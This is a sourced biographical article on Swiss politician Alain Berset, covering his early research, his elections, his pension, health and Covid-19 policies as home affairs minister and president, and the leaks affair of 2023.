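# Alain Berset: from the Swiss government to Secretary General of the Council of Europe

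## How did an economist from Fribourg reach the Swiss government?

Alain Berset, born in Fribourg in 1972, is a Swiss economist and a member of the Social Democratic Party, which French-speaking Swiss call the Socialist Party. He sat in the Council of States, the smaller chamber of the Swiss parliament, from 2003 to 2011. He was home affairs minister from 2012 to 2023, and also President of the Confederation in 2018 and 2023. Since 18 September 2024 he has been Secretary General of the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union.

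### The Swiss system of government

Switzerland is governed by the Federal Council, seven ministers of equal rank with no prime minister above them. Each minister also runs a department. The two chambers of parliament sit together as the Federal Assembly, with 246 members, to elect the ministers every four years, one seat at a time. A candidate needs more than half of the valid ballots, and if nobody gets that many, the members vote again.

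The larger parties normally share the seven seats. The Swiss call this concordance, which Bühlmann (2024), in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, defines as a form of democracy in which the main political forces all take part in government and seek consensus instead of outvoting one another. To decide how many seats each party should get, some parties count voters, some count seats in parliament, and some look at how close the parties' programmes are.

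Political rivals sit together in the Swiss government, so it relies heavily on collegiality, the rule that every federal councillor defends the government's decisions in public, even against their own party. The rule also covers outward behaviour. In December 2011 Ueli Maurer, a minister from the right-wing Swiss People's Party, followed his own re-election from a restaurant with party friends and commented on the results there. Bühlmann describes this as contrary to collegiality.

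The President of the Confederation is one of the seven ministers, chosen to chair the government for a year. The president keeps a ministry and has no authority over the other six. The ministers take turns as president, though parliament still votes each time. On the day it re-elected Maurer, it also elected Eveline Widmer-Schlumpf president for 2012, with 174 votes.

The Swiss parliament has two chambers: the National Council, which represents the population, and the Council of States, which represents the 26 cantons, the member states of the federation. Parties receive seats in the National Council in proportion to their votes, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *La Confédération en bref*. Nearly all cantons fill their seats in the Council of States by majority vote. The exceptions are Jura, since 1979, and Neuchâtel, since 2011, according to the Swiss Parliament. Voters can overturn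 a law in a referendum after both chambers have passed it, and any change to the constitution needs their consent. A Swiss minister therefore needs the agreement of six colleagues, then of parliament, and often of the electorate as well.

### Research on migrants and regional industries

Berset earned a master's degree in political science in 1996 and a doctorate in economics in 2005, both at the University of Neuchâtel. The Council of Europe's *Curriculum Vitae* of its Secretary General lists him as an assistant at the university's institute for research on regional economic development from 1996 to 2000 and a guest researcher at the Hamburg Institute of International Economics from 2000 to 2001. He advised the canton of Neuchâtel's economic affairs department on strategy from 2001 to 2004. He had been a member of parliament for more than a year when he finished his doctorate.

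Judging by its title and subtitle, his 205-page thesis, *Transformation des systèmes locaux d'emploi et compétitivité des régions* (2005), examines how local employment systems change, how this affects the competitiveness of regions, and what role international migration plays.

*Circulation of Competencies and Dynamics of Regional Production Systems* (Berset and Crevoisier, 2006), a journal article on the same theme, gives the argument in more detail. It starts from the observation that open borders push regions to specialise. In each sector, two or three cities or regions end up competing worldwide, and the others drop out. Capital moves freely between the survivors, so it cannot explain why an industry stays where it is. Many economists argued instead that a region keeps its industry because people with the right skills live there. Berset and his co-author Olivier Crevoisier, an economist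 at Neuchâtel, asked what happens if those people also move.

They wrote that migration mainly supplied northern industry with cheap labour in the decades after the war, but that migrants now cluster at the top and bottom of the skills ladder. They hypothesised that the movement of highly qualified workers plays a decisive part in renewing the regional industries that can compete globally. To examine this, they compared the history of three Swiss industries (watchmaking, micro-technologies, and advertising and marketing) with the changing skills of their migrant workers, and used surveys to study the link between the two.

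They argued that the effect of immigration on an industry depends heavily on how migrants fit into the workplace, and did not claim that immigration renews an industry by itself. Their typology of possible outcomes ranges from production structures that have become rigid to new skills and new kinds of business. Three industries in one country are a narrow base for a general claim about migration, so the article is better read as a way of sorting cases than as a measurement of how much migrants contribute.

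### Rewriting Fribourg's constitution

Berset began his political career while working as a researcher. He sat in the local parliament of Belfaux, the commune near Fribourg where he lived, from 2001 to 2003. His more important role was in the assembly that the canton of Fribourg set up to rewrite its constitution, where he served from 2000 to 2004 and led the Socialist group.

Fribourg was a difficult canton for a Socialist. The Christian Democrats had long dominated it. They lost their majority in the cantonal parliament in 1966, and the Socialists made a breakthrough at their expense in 1981, according to Année Politique Suisse's *Ausgewählte Beiträge der Schweizer Politik*. Smaller parties still had difficulty winning seats in the cantonal government, because Fribourg elected its seven members by majority vote. In March 2003 Berset asked the assembly to switch to proportional representation.

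Packiry (2003), in *Election des conseillers d'Etat*, a report for the Fribourg daily *La Liberté*, described Berset's objections to the majority system for electing the cantonal government. Berset argued that it left nearly 30% of the electorate with no prospect of a seat in government and allowed a party without a majority in the cantonal parliament to hold an absolute majority in the executive. The Christian Democrats had softened this since 1981 by limiting themselves to three seats, a practice known as the "spirit of Tavel", which Berset called a sort of de facto quasi-proportional system. He also objected to uncontested elections. At the last cantonal election, six of the seven ministers had taken office in the second round without a single vote, and the assembly had just forbidden such elections for communes and prefects.

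His opponents replied that voters choose personalities, and that people, not parties, run the canton. Antoinette de Weck, of the centre-right liberal Radicals, cited the independent minister Pascal Corminbœuf as proof that a candidate could get in without a big party. Others said the cantonal parliament already ensured representation. The Citizens' group thought the spirit of Tavel made the proposal obsolete. This last objection is weaker than it looks, since a party that limits itself voluntarily can stop doing so. The assembly nevertheless rejected the change by 81 votes to 35.

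Berset had more success with negotiation. Public consultation on the draft constitution went badly enough in the summer of 2003 to alarm the assembly's president, Christian Levrat, a fellow Socialist, who urged the group leaders to sit down together. As Castella (2003), in *Un projet sur le bon cap*, reported, they agreed on six disputed points:

- the preamble
- maternity insurance
- political rights for foreigners
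- balanced budgets
- a council to supervise the judiciary
- the survival of the districts

The full assembly adopted all six, some of them narrowly, and the one on districts passed only with Levrat's casting vote. The left kept maternity insurance and foreigners' right to vote at the communal level, but lost a negative income tax for the working poor and one of its main demands, the minimum wage. Berset saw "objective improvements" in the text and acknowledged the concessions, but hoped to reopen the question of the working poor at the third reading.

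### The Council of States election of 2003

By then Berset had won a seat in the Council of States in Bern, under the majority system. Fribourg sends two members to the council, so voters could support two candidates in the first round, on 19 October 2003. The Swiss Parliament's *47. Legislatur Ständerat* lists the results. The Christian Democrat Urs Schwaller was elected with 39,572 votes, above the 35,557 required. Jean-Claude Cornu, the sitting Radical, came second with 29,133. Berset had 21,295, ahead of two other candidates but almost 8,000 behind Cornu.

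Three weeks later, only Cornu and Berset stood for the remaining seat. Berset won with 55% of the vote, by 28,115 to 22,733. Although turnout had fallen from 45% to 32%, he gained 6,820 votes on his first-round score, while Cornu lost 6,400.

According to Clivaz (2025), in *Sélection d'article sur la politique suisse*, the usual explanation at the time was that Christian Democrats had not turned out for Cornu. Their own candidate had already been elected, and Cornu, a Radical, needed their votes. But the Radicals' national leadership had accepted the idea of giving one of the Christian Democrats' two Federal Council seats to the Swiss People's Party, and one of the two ministers at risk, Joseph Deiss, came from Fribourg.

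The totals are consistent with this account, but they do not show whether Christian Democrats stayed at home or voted for Berset, and Clivaz calls the influence of the national quarrel only probable. The Radicals fell from 18 seats to 14 in the chamber that autumn, and commentators gave the same explanation for their defeat in Schwyz. The Socialists gained three seats to reach nine, matching their best result, from 1979. Berset, at 31, became the chamber's youngest member.

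### Eight years in parliament

In parliament, Berset sat on the committees for finance, for economic affairs and taxation, and for legal affairs, as well as on the Finance Delegation, and he chaired the Political Institutions Committee, according to the biography on Building Bridges' *Alain Berset* page. He was vice-president of the Socialist group from 2005 and presided over the Council of States in 2008–2009. The council's president chairs the sittings, heads the chamber's governing bureau and sets the agenda, according to the Swiss Parliament, so the post gave him practice in running parliamentary business for members of every party.

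From 2006 he also worked as an independent strategy and communications adviser. His own CV, *Alain Berset* (2024), also lists the presidencies of the French-speaking section of the Swiss tenants' association, an association promoting protected regional food names, and Les Buissonnets, a Fribourg foundation for children and adults with disabilities.

In 2007 he and Levrat, by then a member of the National Council, published *Changer d'ère* ("A change of era"), the clearest statement of what he wanted from federal politics at the time. André Gavillet reviewed the book in *Domaine Public No 1736*, an issue of a reformist Swiss periodical, and found it stimulating but uneven (Gavillet, Delley and colleagues, 2007).

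The first part tells how two newcomers discovered Bern in late 2003, when the Swiss People's Party was demanding a second seat in government for its leading figure, Christoph Blocher. Deiss and his fellow Christian Democrat Ruth Metzler knew that one of them would lose their seat, and both courted members of parliament. Deiss took the nine parliamentarians from Fribourg to an Italian restaurant, with plenty of wine. After his re-election, he invited them for pizza, with less wine. The tone then darkens because, on this reading, Blocher's election ended concordance and broke collegiality.

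The second part sets out a programme that puts economics first, from National Bank policy to social policy and trade union action. The two men argued that politics should take precedence over the market, and that the labour market and social security should be treated together. To carry out the programme, they proposed a pact between Christian Democrats, Greens and Socialists for the four-year parliamentary term. Gavillet was unconvinced, because the Christian Democrats stood in the centre and were unlikely to join a coalition of the left, and the three parties lacked a majority in both chambers.

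That was a strong objection to a common programme. But an alliance for a single vote requires less of its members, and in December 2011 the Socialists, Greens and Christian Democrats, together with the Green Liberals, combined to keep Widmer-Schlumpf in government against the Swiss People's Party.

### The election of 14 December 2011

Berset filled the seat of a fellow Socialist, Micheline Calmy-Rey, the foreign minister from Geneva, who announced on 7 September 2011 that she would leave at the end of the parliamentary term. By informal convention, the government includes members from "Latin" Switzerland, the French- and Italian-speaking parts of the country. Of the six remaining ministers, only Didier Burkhalter of Neuchâtel came from there, and the other Socialist, Simonetta Sommaruga, represented German-speaking Bern. The Socialists therefore said they would consider only Latin candidates.

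Of the four candidates who came forward, Bühlmann names Berset and Pierre-Yves Maillard, a minister in the canton of Vaud, as the favourites, ahead of Stéphane Rossini from Valais and Marina Carobbio from Italian-speaking Ticino. In late November the party's parliamentary group nominated Berset and Maillard and left the choice to the Federal Assembly. The nominations upset people in Ticino, which had been waiting years for a seat in government.

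The Swiss People's Party wanted a second seat and nominated Jean-François Rime, who like Berset came from Fribourg. Its first choice, Bruno Zuppiger, had withdrawn before election day over allegations about an inheritance, and his replacement, Hansjörg Walter, would stand only against Widmer-Schlumpf. Rime lost to several sitting ministers in turn, then ran for the open seat.

| Candidate | First round | Second round |
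|---|---:|---:|
| Alain Berset (Socialist, Fribourg) | 114 | 126 |
| Pierre-Yves Maillard (Socialist, Vaud) | 59 | 63 |
| Jean-François Rime (Swiss People's Party, Fribourg) | 59 | 54 |
| Marina Carobbio (Socialist, Ticino) | 10 | – |
| Others | 1 | 2 |
| Votes needed | 122 | 123 |

Berset had twice as many votes as either main rival but passed the threshold by only three. Bühlmann thinks that Carobbio's ten votes probably went to Berset in the second round, which would explain most of his gain. The election was still quick compared with that of Calmy-Rey, who needed five ballots in 2002, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Details of elections to the Federal Council*.

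At 39, Berset was the fourth-youngest federal councillor since the federal state was founded in 1848. Commentators credited the Socialists with a strategic masterstroke, both in the timing of Calmy-Rey's departure and in their choice of candidates. When the seven councillors divided up the departments a few days after the election, Burkhalter moved from home affairs to Calmy-Rey's former department, foreign affairs, and Berset took over home affairs.

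## What did he achieve as home affairs minister and president?

Berset became home affairs minister in January 2012. He describes his portfolio as health, social affairs, culture, youth, equality between women and men, and the fight against discrimination and racism. Despite its name, the department does not run the police. Pensions and compulsory health insurance were his largest responsibilities, and he could change little in either without a new law. Opponents of a law can force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days.

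### State and occupational pensions

Swiss workers rely mainly on a state pension and an occupational pension. The state pension dates from 1948 and is funded by deductions from current workers' wages. For the occupational pension, employee and employer pay into a pension fund, which converts the accumulated savings into a yearly pension when the employee retires. The percentage of savings paid out each year is called the conversion rate. At the legal minimum of 6.8%, savings of 100,000 francs provide 6,800 francs a year.

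Both systems were under strain because the baby boomers were nearing retirement, people were living longer and interest rates were exceptionally low, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *2020 pension reforms* (2017). The minimum rate applied only to compulsory savings, which then covered yearly income between 21,150 and 84,600 francs. More than 80% of employees had benefits above the minimum, and many funds had already lowered the rate on the extra part. Low earners often have only the compulsory part (Heidelberger, *Reform der Beruflichen Vorsorge (BVG 21; BRG 20.089)*, 2025), so a cut in the minimum rate affects them most.

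### The defeat of 2017

Voters had not approved a reform of the state pension since 1995. Berset decided to reform state and occupational pensions together. *Die «Scheinreform» der Altersvorsorge findet keine Mehrheit* (Schley, 2019) traces the plan from that decision. The government's 2014 bill would have set a reference age of 65 for everyone, a year higher than before for women, and let people start drawing a pension at any age from 62 to 70. It would have raised value added tax (VAT) by 1.5 percentage points to support the state pension. It would also have cut the minimum conversion rate to 6%, lowering new compulsory occupational pensions by almost 12%. To compensate, pension funds would have insured the whole wage, including the part covered by the state pension, which would have benefited low earners most.

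The Council of States dropped this compensation. Instead, it added 70 francs a month to all new state pensions and raised the ceiling for couples. The leaders of the Socialists and the Christian Democrats were seen as the architects of this solution. Their alliance resembled the pact that Berset and Levrat had proposed in 2007, but it lacked a secure majority, and the bill nearly failed as a result. A conciliation conference had to settle the differences between the chambers. The National Council narrowly accepted the 70 francs, and in return the Council of States agreed to allocate only 0.6 percentage points of VAT, half of which already went to disability insurance, to the state pension. Both chambers then narrowly passed the package against the opposition of the Swiss People's Party and the Radicals.

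Voters had to approve the tax rise and the law separately, and neither could take effect without the other. On the right, the two parties and the main business associations called the package a sham reform that shifted the burden to later generations. They also objected that existing pensioners would pay the higher VAT without receiving the 70 francs. Supporters answered that existing pensioners would not be affected by the lower conversion rate. On the left, trade unions from French-speaking Switzerland opposed the higher pension age for women and the cut in occupational pensions, although the Socialist Party and the national union federations backed the reform.

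On 24 September 2017, 52.7% of voters rejected the law. The tax rise failed by 2,361 votes out of 2.5 million, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 24. September 2017* (2017), and most cantons rejected it too. VOTO (2017), a survey of 1,511 eligible voters, found that 84% of Swiss People's Party supporters voted No. Among Socialist supporters, 76% backed their minister's reform, but 46% of Christian Democrat supporters opposed it, although their leaders had helped to design it.

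Opponents most often cited the 70-franc supplement as their reason for voting no, followed by the pension age for women and the size of the package. According to VOTO's analysis, no single reason would have been enough to defeat the package, but together they produced a majority against it. This is fairly strong evidence against Berset's method, because the supplement that held the left and centre together in parliament was also the most common reason voters gave for rejecting the reform.

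### The narrow victory of 2022

The government then split the problem in two and dealt with the state pension first. Some relief came from another law, approved by 66.4% of voters in May 2019, which combined a corporate tax reform with higher pension contributions. According to Swissvotes, this law returned the state pension to surplus after deficits from 2014 to 2019.

Berset's second reform, which the government sent to parliament in 2019, kept the pension age of 65 for women and left out the 70 francs. The age rises in four steps of three months, and the first nine age groups of women affected receive compensation that depends on their income (Heidelberger 2023, *Erste mehrheitsfähige AHV-Reform seit 27 Jahren bringt Erhöhung des Frauenrentenalters*). Parliament reduced both the number of age groups and the amounts. Men and women can start drawing a pension at any point between 63 and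 70, and the standard VAT rate went up by 0.4 percentage points to 8.1%. By 2032, the reform is forecast to save the state pension 4.9 billion francs and bring in an extra 12.4 billion.

The Socialists turned against the law because it included no general rise in pensions. Together with the Greens, the unions and women's organisations, they collected 53,209 valid signatures against it. Women's pensions were already a third lower than men's on average, and opponents estimated that losing a year's pension would cost 26,000 francs. Supporters replied that the gap came from occupational pensions, not the state pension, and that having the same pension age for men and women was a matter of equality. Mattea Meyer, the Socialist co-president, spoke of letters from women worn out by decades of juggling work and childcare, and said that the bill concerned "the generation of our mothers" (Meyer 2022,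 *Discours de Mattea Meyer*, in French).

Collegiality required Berset to defend the reform against his own party. He launched the government's campaign and called the reform a compromise in everyone's interest, including women's, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss voters back higher retirement age for women* (2022). The rule makes it hard to know what a minister privately thinks of a bill, but Berset had proposed the same pension age himself in 2014, so his colleagues had hardly forced it on him. Since then, he had lost the compensation that once made it acceptable to the Socialists.

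The law passed on 25 September 2022 by 1,442,591 votes to 1,411,396 (Swiss Federal Council, *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 25. September 2022*, 2023), or 50.55% in favour. In a post-vote survey cited by Heidelberger, 64% of men but only 38% of women supported it. Support was below 30% among women under 65, who stood to lose a year of pension. In Berset's own canton, Fribourg, 54% had voted for the failed 2017 reform, but only 39% voted for this one.

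Berset said that the government accepted the result "with great modesty" and that future work in parliament had to take account of the minority, according to IPE, a trade magazine for pension funds. Barbara Gysi, a Socialist member of the National Council, told Euronews (2022) that the losers were above all low-paid women who could not choose when to retire.

In August 2024 the government admitted that it had overestimated the state pension's future spending, and the Greens and the Socialist women's organisation asked the Federal Supreme Court to annul the vote. The court unanimously refused on 12 December 2024, according to blue News' *Federal Court declares higher retirement age for women valid* (2024). Swissinfo reported that the judges disagreed about how seriously the government's misinformation had violated political rights, but held that legal certainty ruled out an annulment, partly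 because the VAT rise was already in force. The margin was 31,195 votes, so more accurate figures might have changed the outcome.

### The occupational pension reform

After the 2022 vote, Berset told parliament to improve women's position through the occupational pension. A reform was already under way, as the government had asked employers and unions to draft one after the 2017 defeat. Berset attended their first meeting in April 2018. In July 2019 the employers' association and two union federations agreed to cut the conversion rate to 6% and to insure a larger part of each wage, which would mainly help part-time workers, many of them women. A 0.5% levy on incomes would pay for supplements to new pensions.

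Berset promised to leave the compromise as intact as possible, and the government made no changes to it. The small-business association objected that the levy would bring redistribution into a system in which people save for themselves. By February 2020 the Swiss People's Party, the Radicals and the Christian Democrats had all turned against this way of funding the supplements. Parliament rewrote the bill and limited the supplements to about half of the insured people in the first 15 age groups. The government warned that such a bill would struggle in a referendum. The left and the unions fought the new version, and 67% of voters rejected it on 22 September 2024. By then Berset had left the government, and he had started work in Strasbourg four days before the vote.

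The Swiss Federal Council's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 22. September 2024* (2025) completes the official count of the three reforms:

| Vote | Yes | No | Share of Yes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017: reform of both pensions | 1,186,203 | 1,320,952 | 47.31% |
| 2017: linked VAT rise | 1,254,795 | 1,257,156 | 49.95% |
| 2022: state pension reform | 1,442,591 | 1,411,396 | 50.55% |
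| 2022: linked VAT rise | 1,570,813 | 1,281,447 | 55.07% |
| 2024: occupational pension reform | 810,569 | 1,655,513 | 32.87% |

The 2022 law is therefore Berset's main pension achievement, but it relieved the state pension's finances only for a limited time. Année Politique Suisse cites a projected deficit of 2.4 billion francs for the state pension in 2030 even with the reform. In March 2024 voters added to the costs by approving a 13th monthly pension payment, with 58.3% in favour, according to the Federal Statistical Office (2024). On the same day only 25.2% supported an initiative to raise the pension age further, which the government had opposed while Berset was in office.

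### Health costs

Berset had to argue against his own party in two referendums on health insurance. The first was on a managed-care law, inherited from Burkhalter, that would have steered patients into networks of doctors by charging those outside a larger share of their costs. On 17 June 2012, 76% of voters rejected it. The second, in September 2014, was on a Socialist-backed proposal to replace the competing private insurers with a single public one. Berset defended the existing system for the government, and about 62% of voters chose to keep it.

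After that he tried to control health costs mainly through medicine prices and treatment fees. His department reviewed the prices of medicines and, from 2018, cut the fees for many outpatient treatments, with expected savings of about 470 million francs a year. He also proposed packages of smaller measures, which parliament split up and partly weakened. In September 2023 parliament agreed that the government should set targets for the growth of health costs, and that cantons should spend a minimum amount on premium subsidies. Both changes were counter-proposals to more far-reaching popular initiatives, which voters rejected in June 2024.

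Premiums still rose every year from 2013 to 2024 except 2022, when they fell by 0.2%. In his last autumn in office, Berset announced an 8.7% increase for 2024, to an average of 359.50 francs a month.

Berset blamed rising health costs on an ageing population, medical progress and greater use of treatment, and complained that interest groups in parliament blocked savings. His critics on the right said he kept adding regulation and avoided structural reform. Doctors feared that cost targets would lead to rationing, and the left objected that premiums do not depend on income. His defence is partly fair, because cantons plan the hospitals, and doctors and insurers negotiate most tariffs. But he ran the department for twelve years, and his measures did not bring households lasting relief.

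### Culture and equality

Berset had a clearer success with the Film Act. It requires streaming services such as Netflix to invest 4% of their Swiss revenue in Swiss film-making and to reserve 30% of their catalogues for European works. The youth wings of the right-leaning parties forced a referendum, and 58.4% of voters approved the law in May 2022. His department also prepared the government's first national equality strategy, adopted in 2021, but the higher pension age had the widest effect on women.

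### The presidency of 2018

The president chairs the government, breaks ties when it votes, and represents the country abroad. Berset became president in January 2018 at 45, the youngest in more than eighty years. He used the role partly for humanitarian diplomacy, and visited Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh during a four-day official trip.

The hardest issue of the year was the European Union. Switzerland is not a member but takes part in much of the single market through separate treaties. The EU wanted a framework agreement on how Switzerland would adopt new market rules and how the two sides would settle disputes. To put pressure on Switzerland, the EU had recognised the Swiss stock exchange for only one year. The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, led the talks. That summer the unions, close allies of Berset's party, refused to discuss loosening the rules that protect Swiss wages. The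 ministers disagreed, and Berset could not settle the matter. In December 2018 the government published the negotiated text and sent it out for consultation without endorsing it. It broke off the talks in 2021.

### The presidency of 2023

During his second presidency, on 19 March 2023, Berset announced that UBS would take over Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank, for 3 billion francs. Customers had been withdrawing money too fast for the bank to survive. The government used emergency powers to guarantee up to 100 billion francs in central bank loans and to cover up to 9 billion of UBS's possible losses. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, was responsible for the matter, and the government decided collectively, so Berset deserves only a share of the credit or blame. In April the National Council refused to approve the guarantees, but it could no longer undo them. UBS gave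 them up in August at no loss to the state, though the takeover had combined Switzerland's two largest banks into one.

Switzerland sat on the UN Security Council for the first time in 2023 and held the council's rotating presidency in May. On 23 May, a week after the Council of Europe's summit in Reykjavik, Berset chaired an open debate on the protection of civilians in armed conflict.

The war in Ukraine caused him more trouble at home. Swiss law bars exports of war material to countries at war, and buyers of Swiss arms need permission to pass them on. The government therefore refused requests from Germany, Denmark and Spain to send Swiss-made weapons or ammunition to Ukraine. Berset was bound to defend this policy and did so in the newspaper *NZZ am Sonntag* in March 2023, but he also said that he sensed a *Kriegsrausch*, or intoxication with war, in certain circles. Politicians from several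 parties, including his own, objected that the word belittled support for a country defending itself.

### The inquiry of 2022 and his departure

In 2019 a woman tried to extort 100,000 francs from Berset. Parliament's oversight committees examined whether he had misused state resources, including staff and an official car, in connection with the case, and cleared him in June 2022.

On 21 June 2023, Berset announced that he would not stand for re-election in December. Three days earlier, voters had approved an extension of the Covid-19 Act, which he described as the end of the "Covid cycle". He remained in office until 31 December. In his farewell to parliament that month, he admitted that "a lot of things didn't work out" and called this part of political life, according to Swissinfo's *‘Mr Covid’ Alain Berset bids farewell to parliament*.

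## How did he handle the Covid-19 pandemic, and how was that judged?

Switzerland confirmed its first case of Covid-19 on 25 February 2020, according to the Parliamentary Control of the Administration's *Use of scientific findings by the FOPH during the coronavirus pandemic* (2022). As home affairs minister, Berset oversaw the federal health office, so he drafted most of the government's measures and presented them at press conferences almost every week. The Federal Council as a whole made the decisions, and the other ministers could first object to his proposals in writing.

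### The Epidemics Act

The government's main legal tool was the Epidemics Act, which parliament passed in September 2012. Opponents, many of whom feared compulsory vaccination, forced a referendum. Berset defended the law for the government, and 60% of voters approved it in September 2013. It took effect in 2016.

*Situation normale, situation particulière, situation extraordinaire* (2020), a fact sheet from the Office fédéral de la santé publique, describes the law's three stages. In a normal situation, such as a local measles outbreak, the cantons fight infectious diseases themselves. They can quarantine people or ban events, while the federal government mainly provides information, makes recommendations and regulates entry into the country.

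A special situation arises when the cantons can no longer cope and there is a serious risk to health or the economy, or when the World Health Organization has declared an international emergency that threatens Switzerland. After consulting the cantons, the Federal Council can then use a fixed list of powers that normally belong to them. It can ban events, close schools and businesses, order doctors to help, and make certain vaccinations compulsory.

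The extraordinary situation is meant for a disaster like the Spanish flu of 1918. The Federal Council can then issue urgent orders without any other legal basis, and the law does not list what they may contain.

### Closing and reopening in spring 2020

On 28 February 2020 the Federal Council declared a special situation and banned events with more than 1,000 people. Two weeks later it decided to close the schools. On 16 March it declared an extraordinary situation and closed restaurants, bars, leisure facilities and all shops that did not sell essential goods. It also authorised the army to deploy up to 8,000 members, and soon after banned gatherings of more than five people. Unlike the governments of Italy and France, it never ordered the whole population to stay at home, and most factories and building sites kept working.

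In April Berset presented a plan to reopen in stages, "as quickly as possible, but as slowly as necessary". Soundbites like this put him on T-shirts and into songs, according to Swissinfo's *A Swiss at the top of the Council of Europe*. Hairdressers and garden centres reopened on 27 April, and shops, restaurants and compulsory schools on 11 May. The extraordinary situation ended on 19 June. The cantons then regained the main responsibility for measures against the virus, though the special situation stayed in force.

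### The second wave

This division of labour failed in October. From 1 October, cantons could again authorise events with more than 1,000 people. Infections then roughly doubled every week, and by early November Switzerland was recording about 10,000 cases on some days. The Federal Council first urged the cantons to act, then made masks compulsory in indoor public spaces from 19 October. On 28 October it closed nightclubs, limited events to 50 people and ordered bars and restaurants to close at 11 p.m.

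France went into its second lockdown that week, and Germany closed its restaurants a few days later. Several French-speaking cantons also closed theirs, but the Federal Council let restaurants in the rest of Switzerland stay open until 22 December.

Newspapers described a divided government. *Indiscrétions liées aux affaires du Conseil fédéral relatives au COVID-19* (Commissions de gestion des Chambres fédérales, 2023), a report on government leaks by parliament's oversight committees, collects many of these articles. Before the meeting of 28 October, the tabloid *Blick* reported that Berset wanted everyone to wear a mask outdoors in built-up areas. According to the paper, Maurer and the economics minister, Guy Parmelin, both from the Swiss People's Party, accused him of "lousy work". Viola Amherd, the defence minister, wanted stricter rules. The two Radicals, Keller-Sutter and Cassis, supported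 Berset's general approach because they hoped to avoid a second lockdown. The Federal Council required masks outdoors only in busy places.

The arguments continued through the winter. In early December, according to the *Aargauer Zeitung*, the ministers from the centre and right wanted to give the cantons one more chance. *Blick* reported that Berset's side feared a catastrophe between Christmas and New Year. In January Berset asked for the full package of new restrictions within days, and the Federal Council closed non-essential shops and made working from home compulsory from 18 January 2021. Maurer reportedly thought his colleagues were acting out of fear.

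These accounts rely on anonymous sources, some of whom probably wanted to help or hurt Berset. But several newspapers with different political leanings agree that he pushed for tighter rules than some of his colleagues wanted. He therefore shares responsibility for the late response with the rest of the Federal Council and with the cantons. He did not publicly blame the other ministers, which collegiality would have forbidden anyway. In December 2020 he told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that "we were too lax".

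### Vaccination and the Covid certificate

The Swiss medicines agency approved the first vaccine on 19 December 2020, and vaccinations began four days later. The Federal Council never used its power to make vaccination compulsory. By early 2022 almost 70% of the population had received at least one dose, a smaller share than in any of the large neighbouring countries.

The Covid certificate showed that its holder had been vaccinated, recovered or tested negative. At first, people needed it mainly for travel, nightclubs and large events. In early September 2021 Berset still hesitated to extend its use. He then proposed to do so within days because intensive care units were under great pressure, according to the *Tages-Anzeiger*. Maurer and Parmelin objected, but from 13 September adults needed a certificate to enter restaurants, museums and gyms.

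In December the government went further and restricted many indoor venues to vaccinated or recovered people. The milder Omicron variant then spread without overwhelming the hospitals. The Federal Council lifted most measures on 17 February 2022, and the country returned to the normal situation on 1 April.

### How many people died

The Federal Statistical Office counted 76,195 deaths in 2020, 12.4% more than in 2019. The first wave caused roughly 1,500 more deaths than expected. The second wave, from October 2020 to January 2021, caused several times as many excess deaths. Most of the victims in both waves were 65 or older.

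Over the whole pandemic, Switzerland did better than its large neighbours. By the end of 2022 it had recorded about 1,600 confirmed Covid deaths per million inhabitants, compared with about 1,900 in Germany, 2,400 in France and in Austria, and 3,100 in Italy. Countries tested and counted differently, so small gaps mean little, but the gap with Italy is too large for these differences to explain.

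The total also does not show how bad the autumn was. In November 2020, people in Switzerland were dying of Covid at more than three times the German rate. Germany is a wealthy neighbour with a similar federal system, and it closed its restaurants weeks earlier, so this difference is the best evidence that the Swiss government acted too late.

### Criticism and official evaluations

Scientists were among the first to call for stronger measures. The national science task force, which academics had set up on 30 March 2020 and which advised the authorities, did so in October. Other critics accused Berset of restricting freedom too much. Politicians from the Swiss People's Party spoke of a dictatorship, and he became a favourite target of protesters.

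Some ministers objected to the choice of measures. *Blick* reported that in January 2021 Parmelin's department said it would rather see concrete steps in care homes than closed shops. Keller-Sutter's department asked why the federal government was not requiring regular tests for care home staff. This criticism was more precise than the general complaint about freedom, because such tests would have protected the people most likely to die with less disruption for everyone else.

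The health office commissioned an outside evaluation, which appeared in April 2022. The evaluators concluded that the federal and cantonal authorities had mostly reacted appropriately but had been poorly prepared. They also found that the health system lacked digital tools and that it was often unclear whether Bern or the cantons should act. The last finding fits the events of October 2020, when Bern and the cantons waited for each other.

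In 2023 the National Council's oversight committee recognised that the government had involved scientists, but wanted improvements in several areas. The Federal Council agreed that it should make the changes quickly once it had assessed the main evaluations, according to *Covid-19* (2023), a summary by the law firm Walder Wyss. In November 2023, a month before Berset left office, the government opened a consultation on a revised Epidemics Act.

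### Three votes on the Covid-19 Act

Parliament passed the Covid-19 Act in September 2020 because the Epidemics Act did not cover everything the government had done in the first months, such as paying compensation to businesses. Parliament declared the new law urgent, so it took effect immediately and the public voted on it afterwards. Opponents forced three referendums, more than on any other Swiss law in so short a time, and lost all of them.

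| Date | Share of Yes | What voters approved | What the vote did not decide |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 13 June 2021 | 60.2% | Financial aid for businesses and workers, and some extra federal powers | Closures, masks and vaccination, which came under the Epidemics Act |
| 28 November 2021 | 62.0% | The legal basis for the Covid certificate, more aid and contact tracing | Compulsory vaccination, or where people had to show a certificate |
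| 18 June 2023 | 61.9% | Keeping some provisions until mid-2024, including the power to issue certificates | Any new restrictions |

The first result is weak evidence of support for Berset's policy, because a No vote would have ended financial aid that even critics of the restrictions wanted to keep. The second is much stronger evidence, because the certificate dominated that campaign, people were already using it to enter restaurants, and turnout was almost 66%, far above the Swiss average. By the third vote, everyday restrictions had been gone for more than a year.

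### The leaks affair

Throughout the pandemic, newspapers often knew what Berset would propose before the Federal Council had discussed it. In January 2023, shortly after he became president for the second time, this became a scandal. The newspaper *Schweiz am Wochenende* alleged that his communications chief, Peter Lauener, had repeatedly passed confidential information to Marc Walder, the chief executive of Ringier, which publishes *Blick*. Le News' *corona leaks swiss minister denies knowing of leak* (2023), citing Ringier's largest competitor, Tamedia, reported potentially 180 written exchanges. One reportedly concerned Swiss plans to buy vaccines. Ringier said that Walder had nothing to do with any leaks and that *Blick* worked independently.

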